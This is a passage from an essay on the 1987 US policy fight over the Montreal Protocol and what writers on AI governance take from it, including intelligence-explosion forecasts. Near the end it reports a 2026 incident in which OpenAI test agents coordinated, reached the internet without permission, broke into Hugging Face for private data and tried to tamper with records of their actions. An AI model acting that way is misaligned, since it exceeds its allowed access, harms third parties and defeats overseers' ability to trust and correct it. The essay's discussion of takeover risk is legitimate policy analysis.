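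EPA would have found it hard to decide against controls, because the Clean Air Act did not require proof of harm and the agency's own risk assessment was alarming. The agency preliminarily estimated in November 1986 that continued growth in CFC emissions could cause 40 million more skin cancers and 800,000 deaths in the United States by 2075, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Decision Near on Curbs Against Ozone Depletion*.

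The State Department approved its negotiating position on 28 November. EPA head Lee Thomas had recommended a strategy that would give firms a strong incentive to develop substitutes. Officials argued in the request for authority that Benedick later attached to his briefing that a freeze followed by deep cuts would provide a margin of safety while research continued and let industry plan ahead.

Part of the quarrel was over how widely the government had agreed to this position. John Negroponte, the assistant secretary responsible for the talks, described intensive discussions between departments, including Justice. But a later memo to Reagan, the Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), records approval only by “some agencies at various staff levels”. Both descriptions can be true, but neither the President nor his cabinet had considered the position, even though a treaty would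 require new regulations at home.

### Who reopened it

Doubts surfaced in February 1987, when Paul Gigot, a Wall Street Journal writer on a White House fellowship, asked in a memo whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified phasing out CFCs. He preferred a freeze. According to the National Security Archive, Hodel led a coalition that included officials from Commerce, Agriculture, the budget office, the White House science office and parts of the White House staff.

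In *Ozone Negotiations Letter to Attorney General Meese*, Negroponte (1987) identified the Interior Department and the science office as the main challengers. They questioned the science and the effect of cuts on American industry. Interior also argued that Europe and Japan should have to give up CFC sprays, as the United States had done, before anyone scheduled further reductions. Negroponte replied that the United States had already proposed this and failed. Other governments had pointed out that Americans still used more CFCs per person than Europeans, even without the sprays, and that most of the CFCs already in the air came from American production.

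The dispute went to the Domestic Policy Council, a committee of cabinet members under the Attorney General, Edwin Meese. Its staff director scheduled the issue for 20 May and thought the President could take it up in mid-June if necessary (Bledsoe (1987), in *Stratospheric Ozone Status*). At the meeting, Benedick and the NASA scientist Robert Watson briefed the members, including Hodel. That day, the White House's environmental office warned in a memo that it was “quite late for a reversal”. The members did not reach agreement.

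### What Hodel proposed

Nine days later, on 29 May, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal reported that Hodel had suggested a campaign of personal protection. The fullest contemporary account is the Los Angeles Times' *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer*, which credits both papers and describes the campaign as “one possible alternative” to restricting CFCs. It does not identify who told the press. Supporters of controls had the most to gain from the story, but that does not show that they were the source.

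No account quotes Hodel's words at the meeting. His spokesman, David Prosperi, said he did not know Hodel's exact phrasing. Prosperi did not deny that Hodel had stressed urging people to protect themselves, but said Hodel had “no particular affinity” for such a campaign and only wanted the President to see it among several options. An unnamed aide added that Reagan should not be forced into a choice that conflicted with his views on regulation.

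TIME's *Don Hodel's Ray-Ban Plan* gives a stronger version, in which Hodel recommended against signing any agreement and offered hats and sunglasses instead. Later accounts are more careful. A TIME retrospective says only that he "reportedly" made the remark, and *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration* calls the story an "anecdotal report". GovInfo's index *Air Pollution* lists a letter on ozone depletion under Hodel's name in the Congressional Record for 5 June, which may contain his own account.

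The recorded positions of Hodel's Interior Department fit Prosperi's version better than TIME's. In the June memo to Reagan, Interior supports a freeze on CFCs and halons at 1986 levels, and it accepts a 20% cut if the treaty's parties vote for one after a scientific review. Hodel could have softened his stance after the ridicule, but on 29 May Negroponte was already describing Interior's argument as being about the conditions for further reductions. Benedick, however, told his superiors on 9 June that Interior and the science office were raising side issues, such as strict verification and participation by nearly all producing countries, in an “effort to prevent agreement”. Interior may therefore have supported a treaty on paper while attaching conditions that nobody could meet.

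### The argument for personal protection

Hodel's argument had already appeared in a background paper from the budget office, which went to Council members two days before the meeting. The paper noted that changes in behaviour had tended to increase skin cancer and that other changes could therefore reduce it. It is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987).

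The argument for hats and sunscreen is serious because ozone loss harms people's skin only through the ultraviolet light that reaches it, and that exposure depends on how long they spend outdoors and what they wear. At the ratio Tolba had given in Vienna, a 10% loss of ozone would let through about 20% more UV-B. A person who spent a sixth less time in strong sun would receive the same dose as before. EPA assumed in its forecasts of deaths that nobody would make even this adjustment, although the forecasts covered people not yet born.

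Personal protection would also have helped prevent skin cancers that CFCs did not cause, which limits on CFCs could not do. The budget office counted more than 400,000 cases a year of the more common skin cancers in the United States, with about 4,000 deaths, and another 5,000 deaths from melanoma in 1985. A campaign to promote protection could also start immediately, without the consent of Europe or Japan.

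Finally, scientists expected to have better evidence late that autumn, when they would finish rechecking the ozone records. Existing measurements disagreed so much that the budget office's summary ranged from no obvious human effect to a decline two or three times as fast as the theory predicted. If sunscreen could limit the harm in the meantime, the government could delay costly cuts until it knew whether it needed them.

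### Why it was a poor substitute for controls

On the estimates available in May 1987, CFC controls were cheaper than personal protection, which weakens the argument because it depends on protection being cheap. Industry put the cost of a freeze at about $180 million a year in the mid-1990s, and EPA thought a freeze with a 30% cut would cost three to four times as much. For each of about 240 million Americans, that was 75 cents a year for the freeze, or $2.25 to $3 with the cut. A bottle of sunscreen for each person every year would probably have cost more. Not everyone would have needed one, and a 50% cut would have cost more than a 30% cut, but protection was clearly not cheap enough by comparison to be the obvious choice.

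The economists had also prepared an answer in their talking points for the 20 May meeting. They argued that people lose something by staying out of the sun even if they spend no money, because it is “surely worth a lot to people to be able to go outside freely”. An accurate comparison would have to count the lost time outdoors as well as the price of the hats.

People would also have had to protect themselves almost perfectly. The economists estimated that the benefits of a freeze and a 20% cut were about 100 times the costs. Even if hats and sun cream had prevented 90% of the predicted deaths, the benefits of the controls would still have been about ten times the costs. The costs would have exceeded the benefits only if personal protection had prevented more than about 99% of the deaths.

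Nothing suggested that people would come close to the protection required. Prolonged exposure is the main risk for the more common skin cancers, so people would have needed to take care throughout their lives, as would their children and grandchildren. If changes in behaviour had been raising the number of cancers, as the budget office observed, then Americans had been choosing to spend more time in the sun despite knowing that it could burn them, which counts against the proposal.

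David Doniger, a lawyer at NRDC, raised a different objection at a hastily called news conference. He agreed that people should wear hats and sun cream in strong sun, but said that animals, crops and fish could not. In experiments that simulated a 16–25% loss of ozone, yields fell by as much as 25% in about three-quarters of the soybean varieties tested. Ultraviolet light also damaged the larvae of fish, shrimp and crabs, as well as plants at the base of the marine food chain. The evidence was thin, and the simulated losses were larger than the global average loss that scientists expected even if CFC emissions grew by 3% a year. Nobody knew how much ozone loss would seriously damage farms or fisheries. But hats and sunscreen would not prevent any such damage, or the warming that CFCs cause as greenhouse gases.

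Waiting was the weakest part of the plan. If people failed to protect themselves, or crops began to suffer, governments could not quickly restore the ozone, because CFCs last so long in the atmosphere. A treaty was much easier to undo, since the parties could cancel later cuts by vote.

The government also could not simply choose to avoid regulation, although Hodel's aide presented the campaign as a way to do so. Even without a treaty, EPA had to answer to the court, and Congress was considering bills to cut American CFC production by up to 95%.

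### From ridicule to Reagan's decision

Environmental groups nicknamed the proposal the "Ray-Ban Plan", and several called for Hodel's resignation. A spokesman for the company that made Ray-Ban sunglasses offered to set Hodel up as a distributor. A White House official told the Los Angeles Times that the proposal was "not a serious option". In June the cartoonist Herblock drew a cartoon about it, and a reader wrote to the Los Angeles Times (1987) comparing the idea to blaming urban crime on a shortage of bulletproof vests.

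The State Department took advantage of the embarrassment the day the stories appeared, when Negroponte attached both articles to a memo urging George Shultz to write to Meese. In a letter signed on 1 June, Shultz said he would tell the negotiators to continue under their existing instructions unless other departments had compelling objections, in which case the matter should go to the President. Meese replied the next day that the Council could keep working on an accelerated schedule without holding up the talks (Office of the Attorney General (1987)). On 5 June the Senate passed its resolution in favour of deep cuts.

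The Council met again on 11 June and took its disagreements to Reagan on 18 June. By then every member supported a freeze, but they still disagreed about the two later cuts.

| Cut in CFCs | Automatic, unless two-thirds of the parties vote to stop it | Only if a majority of the parties vote for it | Not scheduled yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20% | EPA, State, Justice, Energy, Health, the Trade Representative, the environmental office; Commerce and Defense for all but one CFC | Interior | Science office |
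| Further 30% | EPA, State | Justice, Energy, Health, Defense, the Trade Representative, the environmental office | Interior, Commerce, science office |

The voting rules mattered because slightly more than a third of the parties could keep a cut in place under the automatic rule, whereas half of them could block it by voting no under the majority rule.

The memo to Reagan included a weaker form of Hodel's argument. It said that some scientists thought the long-range projections ignored future changes in medicine and behaviour, and that the Council would consider “non-regulatory options” later. The Interior Department also wanted the United States to seek credit for its 1978 spray ban, but the State Department warned that this would stall the talks.

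Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June, “Right now I don't have the answers.” Six days later he initialled every option the State Department supported, including the automatic 30% cut that only two agencies had backed. His formal instructions, issued on 25 June, describe CFCs and halons only as “believed capable of future depletion” (White House (1987)), which is more cautious than the wording in his diary.

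The decision kept the US position ambitious, though less so than in November 1986. Thomas had told reporters on 29 May that the United States still wanted a 95% reduction within a decade, but the memo gave Reagan no timetable for cuts beyond 50%. It mentioned eliminating the threat from man-made chemicals only as a long-range objective. Officials had already warned in May that a treaty stricter than the draft might not be achievable. Reagan's staff did not publicise the decision, which spared Hodel and his allies further embarrassment.

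### Did cost-benefit analysis decide it?

Sunstein says that a careful cost-benefit analysis resolved the disagreement. He quotes *Ozone Diplomacy*, in which Benedick calls the study by the Council of Economic Advisers a “major break”. Grundmann replies that the analysis was not decisive. He credits a coalition of atmospheric scientists and officials at EPA, NASA, NOAA, UNEP and the State Department that pushed for an ambitious treaty and succeeded despite Reagan's “long time resistance”. Grundmann also relies on Benedick's book and recommends the same chapter that Sunstein quotes.

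The 1987 documents give Sunstein some support. In the Council of Economic Advisers' *Domestic Policy Council with the President Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), talking points for the meeting with Reagan, the economists compare environmentalists to the boy who cried wolf and say they were “initially skeptical” themselves, coming to support a strong treaty only after examining the data. Officials who distrusted EPA could hardly dismiss these economists as environmentalists. The memo to Reagan also has a cost-benefit section, which says both a freeze and a 20% cut were economically justified.

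But the final argument was about the second cut, of a further 30%, and the analysis persuaded few agencies on it. State and EPA had wanted deep scheduled cuts since November 1986, six months before the economists reported. After hearing the results, six other agencies still wanted the second cut to depend on a future vote, and three did not want to schedule it at all. The economists thought the second cut was justified but expected another review first, so an official could accept their figures and still prefer either voting rule.

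Council members had not all received the same account of the study, either. The background paper for the May meeting reproduced most of the economists' paragraph, including the number of deaths avoided, but left out the ratio of 100 to 1 and the sentence that called the further 30% cut economically justified. Even Benedick, who later called the study a major break, was unsure of the economists' position on 9 June. He listed the Council of Economic Advisers as “possibly” among the agencies whose staff questioned a semi-automatic 30% cut.

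Grundmann is therefore right that the coalition came first. Its members wrote the position, negotiated with other governments on that basis, and defended it when Interior attacked. Some officials within the administration also resisted by trying to replace Benedick as chief negotiator that year, as he recalled in 2001.

He goes too far in treating the White House as a single opponent. The science office opposed the cuts, but the economists were also part of the White House. The National Security Council's staff agreed that Shultz should write to Meese, and Benedick thought the Vice President's office leaned towards State's position. In June 1987 Reagan himself chose an option that most of the agencies advising him had rejected. The coalition won because he sided with it, whatever he had resisted earlier.

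Why Reagan did so is still uncertain, and none of the surviving papers from those six days records his reasons. Benedick credited Shultz, whose deputy, John Whitehead, wrote to the White House chief of staff on the evening of the meeting. The National Security Archive also cites the economists' study and the weakness of conservatives in the administration during the Iran-Contra hearings on secret arms sales to Iran. Some scholars have pointed to Reagan's skin cancers, which surgeons removed in 1985 and 1987.

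The memo warned him that if the talks failed, Congress and the courts might impose cuts on American firms alone, which would hurt those firms abroad without saving the ozone layer. The economists made the same argument in their talking points. That risk gave even an official who doubted the forecasts a reason to want a treaty, though it did not settle how strict the treaty should be.

The cost-benefit analysis probably mattered mainly because it took an argument away from Hodel's side. His allies had expected to show that CFC controls would damage the economy, but the President's own economists told them the costs were small. If the economists had concluded the opposite, Reagan would have had a respectable reason to choose Interior's option, and Shultz would have found it much harder to get the automatic 30% cut.

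## What writers on AI take from the Montreal Protocol

Historians still disagree about why Reagan chose the stricter option and why other governments signed the treaty, but writers on AI rarely discuss this. Some cite the Montreal Protocol as proof that states can cooperate, some borrow parts of its design, and others use it to explain why AI will be harder to control.

Most of these writers want international limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some fear that nobody could control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and want to prohibit it. Few of them write more than a sentence or two about the Montreal Protocol.

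### Proof that states can cooperate

Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. The signatories want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, which are uses or behaviours of AI that no country would permit. One example is a system copying itself without human authorisation.

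The organisers mention Montreal when they answer whether such an agreement is possible. They list eight international agreements, five of them on weapons, and in half a sentence credit the Protocol with averting an environmental catastrophe. The list is a fair answer to anyone who thinks states never accept limits on a dangerous technology. But it can't support the organisers' claim that humanity has “consistently” come together when inaction would be too catastrophic, because it leaves out the failures.

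Other writers use Montreal in much the same way. In *The Architecture of the Threshold*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, alexbaxter1 finds "some reassurance" in the treaty's near-universal ratification. Meer, in *I asked ChatGPT whether humanity should regulate AI*, lists it among historic treaties but warns that countries are better at making pacts than keeping them. That warning hardly fits Montreal, whose parties cut CFCs faster than the original schedule required.

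Aaron Scher, who works with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more careful about what a precedent can prove. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a draft treaty for that purpose, Scher (2025) called Montreal an interesting precedent, along with several arms treaties. He said that states had done similar things before "to some extent", and that he was not claiming it would be easy. He only wanted to answer people who dismiss regulating AI development as crazy. Montreal can support that limited argument, whichever explanation of the treaty is right.

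Scher and three colleagues published their draft that November as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They think the risks might justify slowing or stopping AI progress for decades. Scher names the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a core motivation for the treaty, and the book's website has its own draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. That draft acknowledges that its writers are not well versed in international law, but says they have grounded its mechanisms in historical precedent. The site points to treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons for ways to check compliance.

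*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that countries adopt national moratoria on the most advanced AI, turn them into a treaty, and create a single international institution. The paper presents the Protocol as a precedent. It says scientists discovered that CFCs were creating a hole in the ozone layer, and the international community then agreed to phase them out.

That describes the London meeting of 1990 better than the treaty of 1987. In 1987 governments agreed only to halve their consumption, and scientists had not yet settled the cause of the ozone hole. The mistake weakens the paper's argument, because Montreal would be a poor precedent for halting AI before a disaster if governments had acted only after scientists found and explained the damage. The true sequence would have supported the proposal better, at least for the first 50% cut.

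National measures also came before the ozone treaty, but they made it harder to negotiate, because the Toronto Group and the EC each pressed for a treaty based on its own existing limit. Countries with different moratoria on AI could deadlock in the same way.

Many advocates of a ban don't mention ozone. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, argues from nuclear arms control in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* adds the Chemical Weapons Convention. A guest writer for RUSI, a British defence institute, compares today's warnings with those of the scientists who built the atomic bomb. Robinson and Üzümcü's *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) cites nuclear weapons and infectious diseases.

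Weapons treaties are the natural model if the main obstacle is mistrust between rival states, because some of them provide for inspections. But Scher points out that governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies develop AI. CFCs are the closer match in that respect, because the ozone negotiators had to limit a profitable product that firms sold to willing customers.

### Borrowing from the treaties

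Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper for a research workshop in Seoul, makes the most specific use of the ozone treaties. Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and he asks when they should raise the cap. He says earlier proposals concentrated on the restrictions and gave little attention to how they would end.

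Finke looked at earlier agreements, including nuclear treaties, the Paris climate agreement, and the Vienna Convention with its Montreal Protocol. None specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Most only set out how a dissatisfied country can leave.

He then compares possible conditions for raising the cap by four criteria:

1. The condition should be met only when the risk has really fallen.
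2. Every signatory should be able to check whether it has been met.
3. It should leave states enough freedom that they are willing to join and stay.
4. Earlier treaties should have used something similar with success.

Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness does best on the first criterion, but nobody yet knows how to define how much progress is enough. Finke therefore borrows the Vienna Convention's approach of postponing part of the agreement. The Convention left binding limits to a later protocol, but Finke would set them first because he thinks AI develops too fast for states to spend years on research without limits. The signatories would postpone only the conditions for relaxing the cap, which a new organisation would have five years to propose.

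Other proposals resemble parts of the ozone treaties but don't cite them. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement describes a technical body that would update thresholds as AI changes, much as the ozone panels advised on tighter limits. The next table compares these proposals with the ozone rules.

| Question | Ozone treaties | Proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| When do governments agree limits? | Two and a half years after the framework convention | At the start (Finke) |
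| Who can change the rules? | A two-thirds majority can tighten limits for everyone | An executive council, at first the United States and China (MIRI) |
| What if the parties cannot agree on the next step? | Scheduled cuts go ahead | The cap ends after five years unless they extend it (Finke) |
| When can a country leave? | After four years, with a year's notice | After extraordinary events, with four months' notice (Finke) |
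| How do members treat outsiders? | They ban trade in the chemicals | They use export controls or sanctions against any that try to build superintelligence (Persuasion) |

Because AI can develop quickly, Finke proposes a shorter notice period for leaving an AI agreement than the one year in the ozone treaties. He worries that a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he wants members to be able to leave in that time. With a year's notice, the outsider could finish building long before members were free to respond. No country has ever left either ozone treaty, but Finke would drop the withdrawal clause only if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI.

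The Vienna signatories postponed limits partly because, as he says, they were not certain enough to commit to specific measures. But his explanation leaves out the dispute between the Toronto Group and the EC over whose industry would bear the cost. Five years of research might show governments when AI is safer, but it would not settle a dispute over whose companies should benefit from a higher cap.

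Finke also contrasts the exponential growth of AI with the "approximately linear" course of ozone depletion. But the modellers assumed that CFC emissions would grow by a steady percentage, which is exponential growth too. The useful difference is speed, since AI may change greatly between two meetings of a treaty's members, whereas the ozone layer usually did not.

The rule for disagreement matters more. Under the Protocol, a government that disliked the scheduled cuts had to persuade most of the others to stop them. Under Finke's proposal, by contrast, if the parties cannot agree on conditions after five years, they may extend the cap for two more years or let it end. A country that wanted unrestricted AI could just refuse to agree. Finke mentions letting a subset of the signatories decide, which would reduce this problem, but an automatic extension would be closer to what worked for CFCs.

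None of this defeats his recommendation, because he ranks precedent last among the four criteria. He wants to postpone the conditions mainly because nobody can write good ones today, which would be true even if the Vienna Convention had never existed.

Two legal scholars, Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, also favour a framework convention for AI, but theirs is a hybrid that would cover AI broadly and impose specific obligations where states already agree. The Vienna Convention contained no such obligations on CFCs, which came later in the Montreal Protocol, so the hybrid would combine features of both treaties in one text. The danger is that governments already agree mainly on measures that require little of them. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a companion article to the red-lines campaign, also suggests a framework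 convention.

The trade measures Miotti proposes would also work differently from Montreal's. Export controls can keep advanced chips from a country trying to build superintelligence, whereas the ozone restrictions threatened countries outside the treaty with the loss of customers. An AI treaty could imitate this by closing members' markets to AI services from non-members. It might also need something like the Multilateral Fund for countries that give up a chance to develop the technology. Scher's example of such a bargain is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets countries use nuclear power if they do not acquire nuclear weapons.

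Sabel and Victor would probably think that these proposals still miss the most important part of the Montreal Protocol, which is how its institutions promoted experiments. The International Science Council quotes their complaint, made with climate policy in mind, that people have learned “the wrong lessons” from Montreal by neglecting this. For AI, the counterpart would be committees of engineers from competing companies who test safeguards for particular uses and report what worked. Finke's organisation could do that work, though he describes its task as proposing conditions.

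Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* uses climate treaties as its model instead. Finke's survey gives a reason for caution about that model. The Paris Agreement's 194 parties were due to submit new emissions plans in February 2025, but only 57 had done so by September.

### Montreal as the easy case

Sceptics agree that the Protocol worked but argue that AI is too different for that to matter. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from CeSIA, Grey and Segerie (2025) attribute the Protocol's success to scientific consensus, available substitutes and compensation. They think AI moves faster and involves more actors. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie is also a lead organiser of the red-lines campaign, so he evidently doesn't see these differences as a reason to give up on a treaty.

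In September 2024, Dlal marked the Protocol's anniversary on the Effective Altruism Forum. An apparently anonymous commenter replied that people misread the treaty as encouraging for climate, AI and biosecurity, when ozone was “an exceptionally easy problem to solve”. A few firms made CFCs in a small number of plants, and technology could readily replace the chemicals. On this view, we can learn almost nothing about harder cases from the success with CFCs.

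Another commenter answered that the ozone problem still required a joint decision, and that AI development is also concentrated in a handful of frontier laboratories in one country. The commenter thought governments could pause these laboratories for a while fairly easily, but did not claim that this would be wise or make AI safe. This reply covers the number of firms but not substitution. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, but a pause leaves customers without the better AI system they were expecting.

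Scher put the CFC market at around $10 billion when governments agreed the Protocol, and Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, at $4 trillion. The two figures are not comparable, because Nvidia's is the value of its shares, which reflects many years of expected profits. Scher himself guessed that the AI industry was about one and a half orders of magnitude larger, or roughly 30 times. Even an accurate ratio would not capture the whole difference. Limiting CFCs cost much less than the whole market was worth because customers could switch to substitutes, whereas the cost of limiting AI depends on what people would have gained from the systems that nobody builds.

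Grey and Segerie's three conditions describe the phase-out better than they describe the original treaty, which helped bring some of them about. When governments signed in 1987, scientists still disagreed about the cause of the ozone hole, most substitutes were years away, and the Multilateral Fund did not exist. A government that waited for all three conditions before limiting AI would be asking for more than the negotiators had at Montreal.

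The companion article to the red-lines campaign applies similar reasoning to safety without mentioning CFCs. It argues that regulators should first set the required level of safety, as they do for nuclear power stations, even if developers do not yet know how to reach it. But CFC users knew what a substitute had to do, such as clean circuit boards without destroying ozone. Finke considers several tests for safe AI, including one in which paid testers try for a long time to make a system produce harmful output and fail. He does not think any of them would be enough alone, and he acknowledges that many developers treat provably safe AI as intractable. A deadline can speed up work on a safe system, but it cannot guarantee that one can be built.

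Others doubt that there is enough agreement about the danger of AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, contrasts the lack of international consensus on AI risk with the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima. It also reports the view that AI may end up under many overlapping institutions rather than one treaty. The ozone talks began without full agreement on the risk, so disagreement alone need not prevent a first step. But the governments at Montreal at least shared a set of forecasts.

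*AI Red Lines*, a research agenda written at CeSIA, contains a useful example for people who think AI needs no such treaty. OpenAI was at first afraid to publish GPT-2, an early language model. The agenda concedes that banning models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake, although caution was reasonable on the evidence of the time. If governments had turned that early fear into a treaty, they would have given up a useful technology to avoid a harm that did not come, whereas a mistaken limit on CFCs would mainly have made people pay more for substitutes. The best answer to this objection is a treaty that governments can relax, and Finke set out to solve the problem of how to make one. That answer is less convincing if the treaty stops the development that would show whether the fear was justified.

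Scher answers that no country would gain from building a superintelligence it could not control, because the system would destroy its builder along with everyone else. If governments believed this, they would have a stronger reason to stop than the United States had to cut CFCs, and less reason to cheat than in an arms race. But Scher accepts that people do not yet see AI as dangerous in the way they see nuclear or chemical weapons.

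### Which Montreal?

Most of these writers rely on an unstated assumption about why governments signed the protocol in 1987, and their advice for AI depends on that assumption.

| Assumed cause of the treaty | Where the assumption appears | Advice that follows for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A credible prediction | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Agree on forecasts and act before an accident |
| The ozone hole and its explanation | *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* | Have a treaty ready for when a serious incident alarms governments |
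| The interests of states and firms | Grey and Segerie; the sceptic who answered Dlal | Make limits cheaper to accept and staying outside more expensive |
| The provision for revision | Finke | Start with a limit and decide later when to change it |

CeSIA's agenda is unusual in treating the cause of the agreement as an open question. In it, CeSIA asks what the “necessary initial conditions” for the Protocol were, and how 195 countries with such different stakes came to agree. The second question is slightly inaccurate, since only 24 states and the EC signed on the closing day and most of the others joined later. Campaigners for an AI treaty may therefore need far fewer than 195 countries at the start.

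The agenda also says that some treaties have followed a credible threat in under two and a half years, and that fast agreements are commonly made under time pressure. Whether Montreal was that fast depends on when the threat became credible. Governments adopted the Protocol 28 months after British scientists reported the ozone hole, but 13 years after Molina and Rowland published their prediction.

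The difference matters for AI because campaigners disagree about whether to expect an equivalent of the ozone hole. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot", which implies there has already been at least one. The agenda says a big one is unlikely and warns that people could pass the point of no return without noticing. If that is right, and if it was the hole that hurried governments along in the 1980s, an AI treaty could take much longer than 28 months.

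## How far AI meets the conditions of 1987

AI may already have had its equivalent of the ozone hole. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into another company's systems while OpenAI was testing them. When British scientists reported the ozone hole, governments already had a forecast of ozone loss to compare it with. The break-in is harder to interpret because experts have no agreed forecast of the harm AI will do.

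### Is there an agreed forecast?

The closest counterpart to chlorine chemistry is the theory of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) gives the fullest recent account. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

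A company can hire only a limited number of good researchers. If AI systems could do the same work, it could run as many copies as its computers could handle. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's computers could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million top researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. These AI researchers would build better and cheaper systems, so the company could then run even more of them.

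The loop speeds up only if the workforce grows fast enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. The paper expresses this as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

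Historical data from three fields of AI research give averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent doubling time, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

The estimates are very uncertain. In two of the three fields, the 90% interval for λ/β includes values below 1, at which progress slows down. If the ratio were 0.73, the bottom of one field's interval, and β stayed at 1.01, the nine doublings that take 17 months on the central estimates would take about eight years.

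The equation also leaves out limits on data and computing power. If the computing power needed for research experiments grows in step with that of the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues consider that question open. They also lack data on which research tasks will resist automation, and the companies hold much of the information they need.

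Ozone modellers disagreed about the total loss too, but every group predicted heavy losses at an altitude of 40 km. AI researchers have no result as secure as that.

Forecasts of AI progress can draw on measured trends. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks how long a human expert would need for the tasks that AI can complete. That time at first doubled about every seven months, and since 2024 about every three months. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if the recent trend continues, by mid-2028 AI systems will complete tasks that take experts several months. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of their co-authors, goes further in *Automating AI Research* (2026), giving a chance of at least 60% that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

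Others are less sure where the trends lead. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that by 2030 progress will slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that some observers see the use of AI in research as the start of the feedback loop that the computer scientist I. J. Good described in the 1960s, while others compare it to replacing paper with spreadsheets.

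### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of harm

All these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. They resemble the projections of CFC sales. Governments also needed chemistry to estimate how much ozone the CFCs would destroy, and medical research to estimate how many cancers the ozone loss would cause. AI has no accepted equivalent of either step.

Chan and colleagues describe three kinds of harm that an intelligence explosion could make more likely. Dangerous uses of AI could arrive before society has defences against them. People could lose control of AI systems as humans do less of the work of building them. A state or company could become so much more capable than its rivals that existing checks on its power stop working. Chan and colleagues explain how some of these harms could arise. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads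 by itself, while people have to manufacture and deliver a vaccine. They call the impacts uncertain and do not give probabilities for any of the harms.

In lectures in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, put the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He thinks the risk could become serious as early as 2027. The lectures are summarised in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). His estimate is a personal judgement, so another expert cannot rerun it with different assumptions the way the modellers at Würzburg could rerun theirs.

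Expert views on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary widely, according to the International AI Safety Report, as described in the legal blog Inside Privacy's post *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. Scientists also have not agreed on how to measure the risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which followed an international meeting that May, lists ways of assessing it among the research still needed.

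The danger from AI could still be large. The ozone forecasts were precise, yet they greatly underestimated the loss over Antarctica. But a negotiator in 1987 could say roughly how much ozone a freeze would save, while nobody can yet say how much a given limit on AI would reduce the chance of disaster.

Governments have a common scientific text on AI, the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed it, much as DuPont's modellers took part in the ozone assessment. NASA organised the ozone assessment, so American officials who wanted controls could cite their own government's science. American officials who want limits on AI would find that harder with this report, because its list of countries that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States.

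### Are the 2026 incidents an ozone hole?

OpenAI tested the hacking ability of about 1,200 agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents instead coordinated with each other, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Anthropic also published a report on three real-world incidents during its cybersecurity tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents in one of its tests.

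Scientists took more than two years to explain the ozone hole. Investigators found out who was responsible for the break-in much faster. OpenAI published its first account in July 2026, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation in August.

The agents' reasons matter more for policy and are harder to establish. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack computer systems, and they attacked some outside the test. An engineer could conclude that the company needs to isolate dangerous tests better, which would not require a treaty. Christiano thinks the hack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He sees the main differences as that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. But sceptics find those two parts of the forecast the hardest to believe, so an incident without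 them is unlikely to change their minds.

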